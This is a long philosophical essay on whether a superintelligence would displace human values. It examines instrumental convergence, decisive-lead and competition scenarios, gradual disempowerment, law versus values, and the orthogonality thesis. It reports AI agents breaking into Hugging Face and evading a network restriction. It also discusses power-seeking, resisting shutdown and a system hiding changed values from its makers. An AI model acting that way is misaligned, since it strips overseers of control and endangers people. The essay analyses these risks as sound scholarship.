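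In July a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its report *Path to Astra* (September 2026). After another agent got round a network restriction on 20 September, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported that month. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a new model.

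In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies and coordination on the speed of progress. Altman agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing.

These events show that motivational defeaters are more than a theoretical possibility, since companies with a great deal to lose stopped profitable work because it frightened them. It is much less clear that such pauses could prevent an explosion. The August pause lasted weeks, and OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. It was reacting to agents that had escaped their restrictions, which is a reason to build better restrictions and then carry on. Between September and October, the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of coding agents, valued at list prices, rose by 62%. OpenAI says its reporting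 should not be taken to mean that it intends to pursue full recursive self-improvement, but it had also set a goal of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

A defeater has to stop everyone capable of going on, and rivalry makes that difficult. Cadets and staff at the American military academy at West Point agreed, in a discussion with Chalmers, that the United States would not try to prevent AI+, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. President Trump took a similar position in 2026, and CBS News reported that September that he had vowed never to "stifle" AI. Anthropic had dropped an earlier pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, and Semafor reported in February 2026 that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

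Resistance may be more effective where it has nothing to do with superintelligence. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Residents who object to a data centre are probably thinking about electricity and noise, but if chips are the bottleneck, they may slow the self-improvement loop more than an executive's essay does.

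Chalmers's ranking of the obstacles therefore looks doubtful for now. The estimates of the feedback loop suggest that it is still too weak to run by itself. That obstacle is structural and would exist even if everybody wanted an explosion. Motivation would become the main obstacle only once the loop was strong enough, which is also when competitors would have the most to gain by continuing.

### How much growth the argument about values needs

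Nothing in the argument about values requires infinite intelligence, or even growth faster than exponential. The control premise is about systems whose capabilities give them the decisive say in what happens. What matters is how far ahead of people the systems get in the relevant abilities, and whether they get there before people have had time to examine and correct them. (Human values might also lose their influence without any explosion, through many small transfers of decisions to machines, which is a matter for the discussion of control.)

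Thorstad's standard of several orders of magnitude suits the hypothesis as its boldest defenders state it, but it may be much too high for this purpose. A system ten times better than any human team at strategy, persuasion and weapons design might have all the advantage it needed, while one that was a thousand times better at optimising code but no better at anything else might have very little.

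The speed of improvement matters as well as its size. In the table above, the slowest and the fastest schedules both end in a hundredfold increase. With a new generation every 12 months, people would have 49 opportunities to study a system for a year before anyone built the next. They would waste some of those opportunities, but a serious flaw in a system's values would have to escape notice many times. With the halving schedule, they would have less than a day to study the tenth generation before the next one arrived.

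AI progress could be too fast for institutions to keep up with even without an intelligence explosion. Ord considers a case in which AI research follows the same course it would have taken with human researchers, but ten times as fast, so that each year brings a decade's worth of progress. Legislatures, courts and safety researchers would have to respond at roughly their old pace unless AI sped them up too. Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration might never hold in this case, and most of Thorstad's objections would not apply to it, since he is arguing against growth that keeps accelerating through many orders of magnitude.

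A one-off speed-up does not establish the growth premise, however. Three years of research at ten times the usual pace would achieve what human researchers would otherwise have achieved in thirty. Whether that includes superintelligence depends on how difficult it is to build, which cannot be worked out from a growth equation. The speed-up would be enough if people would have built superintelligence by the 2050s anyway. But if it is centuries away, or present methods will level off well short of it, the self-improvement loop would have to sustain itself for a long time, and there is still little evidence that it would.

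## Whether greater intelligence would give AI systems control over what happens

According to the control premise, once superintelligence exists, its values will largely determine what happens. This does not follow from the growth premise, because intelligence alone does not give a system power. A system that could design a much better computer chip would still need a factory to make it, and the factory would need machines and materials from many other firms. The economist Robin Hanson makes a similar point against Chalmers in a blog post, *Seek Peace, Not Values*. He argues that what anyone can make depends on the price of inputs, and so on the whole world economy. He therefore thinks it misleading to treat a system's capacity to create other systems as internal to it.

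To control events, a system would need resources such as money, energy and computing power, and ways to act, such as permission to run programs, send messages or give people orders. It would also need a lead over anyone who might oppose it, since its intelligence would give it no advantage over equally intelligent rivals. Finally, it would need goals that make control worth having. A system whose only goal was to finish a translation and then stop would have little reason to take control of a government.

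Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, give a similar list for catastrophes that an AI system causes on its own. The list includes autonomy, access to outside systems, persistence and weak safeguards as well as capability, and they reject the simple inference that more capable AI is more dangerous.

Intelligence can help an AI system obtain what it lacks. It might earn money, persuade someone to give it access, or find a flaw in the software that confines it. But people decide what resources and access it starts with, and they have a strong motive to be generous, because an AI agent that can use tools is much more useful than one that cannot.

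### Why many different goals might favour control

The usual reason for expecting AI systems to want control is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will share many intermediate ones. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued for it in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its best-known form in 2012. Bostrom's intermediate goals, as *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists them, are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, better cognition, better technology and more resources. For resources, the argument goes roughly like this:

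1. An AI system has a final goal and chooses the actions that give it the best chance of achieving that goal.
2. More resources would improve its chances for almost any final goal. A system that wants to prove a theorem can use more computers, and once it has a proof it can use them to check for errors.
3. The system therefore has a reason to acquire resources, and no obvious point at which to stop.
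4. People own or use most of the resources within reach, and they might switch the system off.
5. The system therefore has a reason to take resources from people and to stop them from interfering. If it can do so at little cost, it will.

The argument for catastrophe does not assume that the system dislikes people. Its weak point is the assumption that a system with a reason to do something will do it, however drastic it is. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that many authors fail to distinguish. The first is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. The second, stronger claim is that many intelligent agents would probably pursue power. The third is stronger still, and the argument for catastrophe needs it: that these agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently if they succeeded. Thorstad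 points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

The example shows that usefulness alone is not enough to reach step 5. It is less reassuring about AI, because Thorstad is stopped by values that a machine may not have. He thinks language models give some grounds for optimism. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine that it was superintelligent and had the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model's description of what it would do is weak evidence of what an agent will do in the middle of a task. For example, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 could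 presumably have explained why breaking in was wrong.

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried in 2021 to give the argument a mathematical basis. In a simplified version of their model, a system can let people switch it off, which leaves it in a single state for ever, or it can enter a room and settle in any of three states. Each of the four states has a different reward, and there are 24 ways to assign the rewards. The off state has the highest reward in only 6 of these, so the system does better to stay on in the other 18. With 99 states in the room, staying on would be better in 99% of cases. Turner and colleagues conjectured from such results that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

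Thorstad's main objection is that the number of states depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Engineers could replace the off state with "Dreamland", a closed network of harmless states in which the system does nothing but count sheep. If Dreamland has 97 states and the room has three, then by the same reasoning the system would favour Dreamland in 97% of cases, and engineers could make AI safe by adding more such states. If a sensible system would regard all those states as much the same, then the number of states is not a good guide to its behaviour.

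The number of possible reward assignments also does not show which of them training is likely to produce. Thorstad could rob, blackmail or murder an old lady instead of helping her across the road, but having many harmful options does not make him more likely to choose one.

These objections seem to defeat the theorem as evidence about real systems, but they do not defeat a weaker form of instrumental convergence. According to *The Veto Variable*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow holds that randomly chosen desires would bias agents towards certain choices without guaranteeing them. *The Veto Variable* defends convergence on other grounds but concedes that an incentive's direction is not enough to make a prediction without knowing its size. According to Thorstad, Gallow also argues that disempowering people might reduce an AI system's options, because it would have fewer agents to deal with.

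Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. He doubts that the claim predicts much in general, because we often cannot tell which of two options brings more power without knowing what the agent wants. He thinks it predicts more for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, and the control premise assumes that a superintelligence would be such an agent. How seriously to take instrumental convergence therefore depends partly on whether any system will be in that position.

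Displacement also requires less than the catastrophe Thorstad has in mind. A system that shared Thorstad's scruples about robbing a bank might still buy one, and human-centred values could lose most of their influence through undramatic acts of this kind.

### One system gains a decisive lead

Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe the best-known route to displacement, in which a single project reaches superintelligence first and gets so far ahead of its rivals that nobody can resist it. Bostrom calls the result a singleton, a world with one decision-making agency at the top. If AI capability doubled every year, a project 13 weeks ahead of its nearest rival would be about 19% more capable. If it doubled every week, the same lead would make the project more than 8,000 times as capable.

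*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that such a lead might let a state subdue its enemies without disturbing nuclear deterrence, for instance with a cyberweapon that destroys a country's infrastructure. Or it might give one state a "strategic monopoly", in which it could locate every hidden submarine and missile launcher and other states could no longer strike back. The paper compares a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

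Hendrycks and colleagues also give a reason to think nobody would get that far. States that fear a rival's AI project can sabotage it by hacking the training run or, in the extreme, attacking the data centre. They think this threat already constrains the major powers, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation does. The threat would work only if rivals noticed the danger in time, and rapid software progress inside a single data centre might be hard to see from outside.

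In his earlier paper, Thorstad raises different difficulties. If superintelligence emerges slowly, other projects have time to compete and people have time to react. If the systems are also less powerful than Bostrom supposes, someone has to show how ordinary abilities such as hacking, making money and influencing people could together destroy humanity or permanently curtail its potential. Thorstad notes that even deliberately using every existing nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of that. Extinction would therefore be hard to cause, but displacement would be easier, since conquerors have often taken control of societies whose members mostly survived.

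A decisive lead does not settle whose values would prevail. If the superintelligence obeyed the government that built it, that government's values would determine what happened. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about an unshakable totalitarian regime, which would be terrible for most people but would still rule according to the values of a few humans. The control premise holds in this case only if the system acts on its own goals.

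### AI systems compete

Alternatively, no system may get far ahead, and many may compete for money, computing power and customers. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom worried that competition among advanced minds might favour those that devote nothing to whatever makes life worthwhile. Dan Hendrycks applied similar reasoning to companies and armies in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Selection requires that systems differ, that successful ones pass on their traits through copying or imitation, and that those traits affect success. If serving human ends puts systems at a disadvantage, those that do it least will tend to spread, even if no system ever decides to harm anyone.

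How quickly selection reduces the share of firms that spend money on people depends on how much that spending slows their growth. Suppose AI-run firms earn 10% a year on their capital. Half the capital belongs to firms that spend a tenth of their returns on people, and half to firms that reinvest everything. The first group grows by 9% a year and the second by 10%, so the first group's share of capital takes about 500 years to fall to 1%. If returns were 100% a year, it would take about 90 years. Even if selection never stops, it may be slow, and people could do a great deal in the meantime.

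It is also unclear whether serving people is a handicap. While people have most of the money, a firm that gives them what they want has an advantage, and developers copy the models that sell. People could also tax every firm equally to pay for human needs, so that no firm would fall behind by contributing, though this requires an authority that can reach all of them. Bostrom saw a singleton as a possible remedy for harmful selection, but a singleton is also what people fear a decisive lead would produce.

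Even without such an authority, a system that cared about people could grow as fast as its selfish rivals by reinvesting everything for a century and then spending the proceeds on people. But people would still need food during that century, and the system would have to keep its values through repeated redesigns.

### People hand over one function after another

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could lose control without anyone seizing it. It argues that economies, states and cultures currently serve human interests fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. A less obvious reason is that these systems need people's work. For over a century, about 60% of American national income has gone to labour, and consumer spending now makes up about 70% of the economy. Employers pay people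 for work they need done, and because those people can then spend money on coffee, other people grow it.

States have needed people too, as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need has helped push governments towards public education and wider political rights, and contributed to the transitions to democracy in South Korea and Taiwan. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have much less reason to care what its citizens thought.

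Each step of the handover might look sensible. A company lets an AI system choose its suppliers because the system chooses better than the purchasing department. Later it lets the system plan investments, and competitors that insist on checking every decision fall behind. Young people stop training for work they expect machines to do, so after some years few people could check the decisions even if the company wanted them to. The directors then no longer know when to overrule the system, although they still have the power to.

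Other institutions might not correct the problem, because companies that profit from automation can use the money to influence politics and public opinion. If AI systems produce much of what people read and watch, they may also affect what people value.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of what happens. They compare this to the Indigenous cultures of North America, which in some ways are more vibrant than ever but are marginal within modern states. In the absolute case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can no longer afford necessities.

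Gradual disempowerment requires neither an intelligence explosion nor hostile goals. AI only has to become better and cheaper than people at most work, which could happen over decades of ordinary progress, even if every system did exactly what its owner asked. Thorstad's objections to instrumental convergence therefore do not apply to it, and his doubts about growth matter much less. Nor does it require the control premise, because the outcome might result from competitive pressures that no person or machine had chosen.

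One reply is that people can delegate work without being disempowered, as passengers do when pilots fly the plane and governments do when civil servants draft the rules. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people who delegate may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing whoever does the work, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Disempowerment is permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain control. Kulveit and colleagues give plausible reasons why regaining control might become harder, but those reasons depend on the relative strength of social pressures, which nobody has yet measured.

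*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such accounts for combining gradual human disempowerment with uninterrupted progress in AI. The two may not go together, because AI companies depend on power stations, chip factories and paying customers. If millions of people lost their incomes, they would buy less and might elect governments that obstructed the companies. Residents have already stopped data centres for much less serious reasons. However, an interruption would only delay disempowerment unless people used the time to secure their position.

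Redistribution might help. Thorstad mentions windfall clauses, which would require AI companies to share profits above a certain level. These could keep people fed and housed, but people who live on a company's payments have less power over it than they would if it needed their work.

The three routes make quite different assumptions:

| Route | Growth in AI capability | Goals of the AI systems | What else has to be true |
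|---|---|---|---|
| One system gains a decisive lead | Fast enough to outrun every rival | In conflict with human goals, and easier to achieve with control | The system can act in the world, and nobody stops it in time |
| AI systems compete | Enough to make AI systems the main competitors | Varied at first, but the least generous spread | Serving people is a handicap, and nobody can impose limits on everyone |
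| People hand over functions | Enough to make AI better and cheaper than people at most work | Any, including complete obedience | Institutions serve people largely because they need them, and people cannot reverse the handover |

### Hanson and Chalmers on law and values

Hanson thinks people worry too much about what machines will value and too little about whether they will keep the law. In an early post, *Prefer Law To Values*, he asks readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. They would look for a place where they could prosper and where the law protected them from theft and violence. They would hardly seek out a nation of short, stupid and sickly people, or study surveys of the inhabitants' values. While machines are not vastly more capable than people, Hanson says, people should want them to be as able and law-abiding as possible, because able partners are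 worth more. Once machines are vastly more capable, the choice is more like picking a country to retire in, because people then have few skills to offer and mainly need the machines to respect their property.

Chalmers wrote that a powerful AI with the wrong values would bring disaster. Hanson replied in *Seek Peace, Not Values* that Chalmers had given no reason to fear robots beyond the usual reasons to fear foreigners. Hanson argues that fear of strangers made sense for our distant ancestors, who could keep the peace only with people they knew. But people have since developed trade, contracts, law and treaties, which work even between parties that want different things, as long as they understand each other well enough to predict each other's behaviour.

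People may also fear that richer newcomers will outbid them. This happened to those who loved working with horses when cars arrived, and most of the horses could no longer earn their keep. But for goods in limited supply, such as houses with a sea view, shared tastes make matters worse, so people who want these houses would face less competition from robots with different tastes. Hanson thinks modest savings and secure property rights could keep many descendants alive. He takes the risk of war and theft seriously, but thinks people prevent these mainly by making commitments and monitoring one another, and much less by being alike.

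After readers objected, Hanson added that he was not denying that robots might be dangerous or that their values mattered. He complained that a preoccupation with how far those values differ from human ones distracts people from better ways to keep the peace. He recommended that people and robots live intermingled, so that alliances cut across the division between them, and that both use the same institutions to settle disputes.

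In *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict* (2012), a commentary on Chalmers's paper, Hanson argued that the conflicts Chalmers describes are common between generations. The old lose power to the young, who are often more capable and do not share all their values. As Chalmers summarises Hanson's proposal, the old can use contracts to pay the young to preserve certain loyalties.

Chalmers answered that the comparison fails because AI+ would be enormously more powerful than humans. It is far from clear that people could offer such systems enough payment, or that the systems would have much incentive to respect human law. Both depend on what the systems value. Even systems with fairly human motives might not keep to the bargain, as encounters between indigenous and invading societies suggest. Chalmers concluded that anyone who relies on Hanson's institutions must still ensure that the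 systems' values fall within an appropriate range.

The generational comparison also leaves out much of what protects the old. Most young people love their parents. They also have a stake in how their society treats old people because they expect to be old one day, whereas an AI system has no prospect of becoming human.

Hanson's case does not depend on AI systems caring about people, though. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains how law might restrain them anyway. Law works because a very large group commits to siding with the victim whenever some members try to dominate others. Anyone who wants to rob a weak minority has to persuade a majority (weighted by power) to change sides at once, and risks punishment for trying. Those who join in also set a precedent for robbing minorities, and they may be the next one. On this account, the gap between humans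 and AI systems matters less than Chalmers suggests. Millions of AI systems of similar strength would find it hard to organise a betrayal, however weak the humans were. Three systems that together outweighed everyone else would find it much easier, and a single dominant system could act alone.

The post also identifies a weakness that remains even when power is widely spread. If an obvious line separates the victims from everybody else, conspirators can expect others to join them, and those who join can expect not to be robbed themselves. The line between humans and machines is very obvious. This supports Hanson's advice to mix the two groups and give them the same laws, though people would have to do this while they still had the power to.

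### People who own capital but supply no useful labour

The dispute is easiest to judge in a case where human labour has become worthless and people have only their property to offer. Suppose everyone obeys the law, people own 99% of all capital, and AI systems with the legal right to own property hold the remaining 1%. Capital earns 10% a year. People spend two-fifths of their returns on living expenses, while the AI systems reinvest all of theirs, so human wealth grows by 6% a year and AI wealth by 10%.

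After about 124 years, the AI systems own half of everything, and after about 248 years they own 99%. Human wealth grows more than a thousandfold in the first 124 years. By Hanson's standard this is a success, and it roughly matches his prediction that people's "retirement income" should buy them "a comfortable if not central place" from which to watch. Law can keep people safe and rich in this way, but it doesn't prevent their values from being displaced, because after 248 years human spending directs only 1% of the economy.

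People's comfort is less certain when it depends on goods in fixed supply, such as land. If the price of land kept pace with total wealth, people who together could once have bought nearly all of it could eventually afford only about a hundredth. Those who had bought land early and never had to sell would be fine. These figures also treat people as one group, although some own a great deal and many own almost nothing. Those without capital would depend on other people's generosity from the start.

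If AI systems cannot own property, however, people's share stays at 100%, and secure property rights protect their influence as well as their comfort, provided that they still direct what they own. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would still do so, because AI systems might make decisions too quickly and in too much detail for owners to follow. A shareholder who cannot tell whether managers are serving her interests has legal title and perhaps an income, but little control.

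Chalmers's objection is about why anyone would keep respecting owners' legal title to their property. According to *Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, robbery seems to be profitable when the property is worth more than the cost of taking it plus whatever the owner would have produced. Owners who supply no labour produce nothing, so only the cost of taking the property protects them. That cost may be high for a long time if many AI systems rely on the same property law to deal with one another, but it may be close to zero if one system dominates.

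Humans could lose their wealth through changes in the law as well as through robbery. AI systems with political influence, or a government that depended on revenue from them, could raise the tax on idle human capital every year. Hanson partly acknowledged this when he wrote that citizens of a democracy might worry about immigrants who could vote to overturn the law under which they prospered.

Chalmers therefore seems right that law cannot replace values altogether. People with no useful labour to offer would need at least some powerful systems to keep honouring their claims even when doing so no longer benefited those systems. But this requires much less than AI systems sharing human values in general. A machine might have no interest in music, friendship or human happiness and still keep its agreements with people too weak to enforce them.

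## Whether intelligence brings human or moral values with it

A machine that keeps its agreements with people who cannot enforce them must care about something besides its own advantage. According to the independence premise, greater intelligence does not by itself give a machine that concern, or any other human or moral value. If the premise is false, AI builders could worry much less about which values to instil.

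### What Hume and Kant would predict

Chalmers traces the disagreement to Hume and Kant. Hume held that people can use reason to discover facts and find ways to get what they want, but not to decide what to want. Someone who learns that her glass contains poison will put it down if she wants to live, but the same belief gives her a reason to drink if she wants to die. Kant held that ends themselves can be irrational, whatever else a person wants, and that a fully rational being would be fully moral.

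Suppose the first system in an intelligence explosion values scientific progress and nothing else. If Hume is right, each successor will be better at science and at obtaining laboratories, but its greater intelligence will give it no reason to want anything different. Barring accidents, the superintelligence at the end will want what the first system wanted, so the outcome depends heavily on the people who chose that goal. If Kant is right, and if systems become more rational as they become more intelligent, a later system may realise that it is irrational to care about science and not about the people its experiments kill, and so give up the goal it inherited.

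If the Kantian view is right, Chalmers says, an intelligence explosion might bring a "morality explosion", and the resulting systems would presumably be benign. But people would find it harder to constrain the values of later systems, which might reject what their predecessors passed on. If someone built a system to put human interests first, its tenth successor might consider this preference irrational. The Kantian view therefore gives more reason to hope that later systems would relieve suffering than that they would give humans special standing.

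Chalmers, who leans towards Hume, points out that the hopeful prediction does not follow directly from Kant's view. A system could be highly intelligent without being rational in Kant's sense, particularly if that sense already includes a concern for morality. Intelligence might also affect values without making them more moral. For example, more intelligent systems might tend to be more curious without being kinder.

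### What the orthogonality thesis claims

The best-known defence of the independence premise is the orthogonality thesis, from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Bostrom claims that "more or less any level of intelligence" could, at least in principle, be combined with "more or less any final goal". A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.

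The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent system with an urgent goal of becoming stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis fits well with Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate action, but it could be true even if they sometimes can. A system might have another desire strong enough to override any such motivating belief. It might be extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. Or it might be so alien that nothing in it corresponded to human beliefs and desires.

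The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday, and who would therefore choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain next Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom takes no stand on that, but argues that the man could still be superb at planning. Skill at planning is what would make a system powerful, so showing that a goal is irrational does not show that no powerful system would pursue it.

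The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, but the argument about displacement depends on which are likely. Suppose that 99 out of every 100 superintelligences people might realistically build would come to share human values because of their intelligence. The orthogonality thesis would still be true, because the hundredth would combine superintelligence with some other goal, but there would be little reason to expect displacement. The thesis also allows for a superintelligence devoted to human welfare, since it holds that almost any goal can go with superintelligence.

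*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people overestimate the chance of hostile AI because they move from the modest claim to the strong one. Bostrom notes that a logically possible combination may still be hard to produce, so engineers might struggle to give a superintelligence the goal they wanted. But he also writes that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. The orthogonality thesis does not support this claim, which is about likelihood. The claim was natural to believe when people imagined programmers writing down an AI's goals, but it is much less obvious for systems that learn from human writing.

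The independence premise must therefore mean that intelligence does not make human or moral values likely in the kinds of systems people will build.

### The paperclip maximiser

Bostrom's most famous example is an AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen 2016) describes a paperclip company that happens to be the first to build such a machine. The machine bears people no malice, but it turns all available resources, including them, into paperclips.

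Suppose a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips reads all of moral philosophy. If Hume is right, it will learn what people consider wrong, which of them are likely to interfere and how to reassure them, but nothing that gives it a reason to make fewer paperclips. It could ask itself whether to keep its goal, but it would choose whichever option led to more paperclips, and giving up the goal would probably lead to fewer. If Kant is right, the machine is making a mistake. But a Kantian would also have to show that the mistake would hinder the machine, because an irrational machine could still make a very large number of paperclips.

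The example is good evidence that the combination is possible, since nothing in the description seems contradictory, but weak evidence that it is likely. Someone would have to give a machine this goal, and Petersen points out how hard that would be. The goal leaves open whether staples count as paperclips, and whether paperclips count if they are 20 nanometres long, snap at the first touch or exist only in a computer simulation. A programmer could answer some of these questions in advance, but the machine would have to work out the rest.

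### Whether working out a goal leads to ethics

Playing devil's advocate, Petersen argues that the need to work out a goal makes ethical superintelligence more likely than Bostrom allows. His argument has roughly five steps:

1. Nobody can fully specify a complex final goal in advance, so a superintelligence with such a goal must learn what it is.
2. Learning requires a standard of success. The standard cannot be a further goal, because that would then be the real final goal. Petersen proposes coherence instead: the system looks for the version of its goal that fits best with everything else it believes and wants.
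3. A coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves. Sharon Street, another philosopher, describes a woman with Parfit's indifference to future Tuesdays. She books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save money on the anaesthetic, but knows that she will refuse to go when the day comes, so she has to hire thugs to drag her there.
4. Software can be split and copied, so there is no sharp line between a system's future self and a descendant that continues its goal. Nor is there a sharp line between its past self and the people who designed it.
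5. The system must therefore fit its goal together with its designers' goals. No sharp line separates these from other people's goals either, so it must take everyone's into account. Petersen thinks that this plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

On this account, the paperclip maximiser would ask why anyone wanted paperclips. It would conclude that it should make useful ones, which require paper and people who want to clip it together.

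The first two steps are plausible, and today's AI systems learn most of what guides their behaviour. The third step adds less support than it seems to, because an agent can be consistent over time and still be wicked. Petersen cites Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who tries to maximise suffering.

Petersen's argument is weakest where it moves from a system's future selves back to its designers. A system can know what its designers wanted without wanting it too. A daughter may learn that her parents had her so that somebody would take over the farm, understand this completely, and still become a dentist. Petersen could reply that the daughter has goals of her own, while the machine has to consult its designers because its goal is unfinished. That gives the machine a reason to ask them whether staples count, but once it knows enough to start work, it has no obvious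 need to take account of anyone else's goals.

Petersen also admits an exception for goals so simple that a system would not have to learn them. He thinks people would still be in serious trouble if engineers could specify a paperclip by its exact alloy, shape and size, and if such a goal were enough for genuine superintelligence. He considers the claims in his argument much less plausible together than individually, and puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30%. Even if they were ethical, a system that took account of every creature's goals might give humans no special standing.

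### Whether "intelligence" means the same thing throughout

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, raise a different objection. They reconstruct the usual argument for existential AI risk using two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first requires general intelligence, which people have and which includes the ability to reflect on goals. The second is true of instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving a given goal.

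A chess program can play better than any human and still threaten nobody, because it processes only what happens on the board. To become dangerous, it would have to reason about things beyond the game and work out that getting more electricity or killing its opponent would improve its results. But reasoning beyond the game can also lead a player to question the goal, as when an adult sees that winning isn't the point and lets a small child win.

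Müller and Cannon imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. To be a threat to humanity, it must be able to think that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that its chances would be better if everyone were dead. Yet it apparently cannot think that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that it should avoid stabbing people because stabbing hurts. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary, and ask why a system that can recognise what is relevant to its goal can't also recognise that it ought to reflect on the goal.

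They are right that nobody can define intelligence as skill at finding means and then assume that any system able to overpower humanity is intelligent only in that sense. But a defender of the independence premise can draw the line elsewhere, between the thoughts a system can have and the thoughts that change what it does. AlphaGo+++ could have every thought on their list, and it would need many of them, because it could hardly bribe or outwit people without understanding what they find honourable or cruel. But to decide whether something is more important than Go, it needs a standard, and if all it wants is to win at Go, winning may be the only standard it has.

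Müller and Cannon answer this kind of argument by noting that people do reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the result. However, people have many goals and judge some of them by others, as when a man gives up gambling because he already loves his children. The human example shows that generally intelligent beings can revise their goals, but not that beings with very different goals would revise them in the same direction.

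Müller and Cannon consider two ways to repair the argument. The first is to claim that no goal is better than any other, so there is nothing for the system to discover. They object that people who warn about AI have neither stated nor defended this relativism. The second is to claim that a system might see that its goals were wrong and yet not be motivated to change them. They accept that this is possible, but say that it needs a substantial defence and that the argument would then no longer require the orthogonality thesis. The demand for a defence is fair, but dropping the thesis would do little harm to the argument about displacement, which needs only the independence premise.

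### Whether knowing a moral truth is enough

Moral realists, who believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks, have a reason to doubt the independence premise. A superintelligence would know far more than people do about physics and medicine, so it would presumably know more about morality too. If cruelty is wrong, it would find this out, and anyone who knows that cruelty is wrong has a motive to avoid it.

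The last step is doubtful because knowing a moral truth need not motivate anyone. A con artist may know that it is wrong to take a widow's savings and take them anyway. A realist might answer that the con artist feels some reluctance but his greed is stronger. In that case, a superintelligence could also feel some reluctance and still do as it liked. The realist might instead answer that the con artist does not fully understand what is wrong with his behaviour, since full understanding would have stopped him. But then full understanding takes more than the cleverness that makes him good at fraud, and a superintelligence might lack that understanding too.

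Bostrom makes the second of these replies. He grants for the sake of argument that there are objective moral facts and that anyone who fully comprehended them would act on them, but argues that a system could have flawless instrumental rationality and still lack some other faculty needed to comprehend them. To refute the independence premise, a moral realist would have to show that whatever makes a system powerful also tends to give it moral knowledge that motivates it to act. This may be true, but it does not follow from the existence of moral facts.

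A superintelligence that knew the moral truth and acted on it might also disappoint people who care about human-centred values. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the best outcome ethically, and that a superintelligent being might accept these arguments, though they do not advocate this view.

### Reasoning that leads away from human values

Better reasoning could even make a system's values less human. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) describes how this might happen through evolutionary debunking arguments, which challenge people's values by explaining where they came from. In the paper's example, inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce, a woman believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that somebody gave her a pill designed to make her believe it. The belief might still be true by coincidence,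 but she is no longer justified in holding it. Debunking arguments put natural selection in the place of the pill. For instance, people may favour their own group because this helped their ancestors survive, and they would have come to favour it whether or not it deserved special treatment.

Some philosophers use such arguments against particular values, like egoism, retribution or the priority of humans over other species, while others use them against all moral values. Philosophers disagree sharply about whether the arguments work, but Dale and Saad point out that even an unsound argument could change a system's values if the system accepted it.

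Debunking arguments would be hard to keep from a capable system, because their premises come from biology and the theory of knowledge and are scattered throughout any large body of text. Training a system to accept only the good ones might also go wrong. A system that learned to reject bias against other species as a relic of tribalism might go on to reject special concern for friends and family for the same reason. It might also apply the reasoning to its own values, which came from people whose values natural selection had shaped. If it changed its mind during training, it would have a reason to hide this until its makers had released it.

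Dale and Saad would rather have systems that respond too little to these arguments than too much, because a mistaken change of values could make a safe system dangerous, while a correct response to one argument would not make a dangerous system safe. They suggest giving power to a parliament of AI systems with very different outlooks, which could act only when most or all members agreed. They hope that no single argument would persuade all the members.

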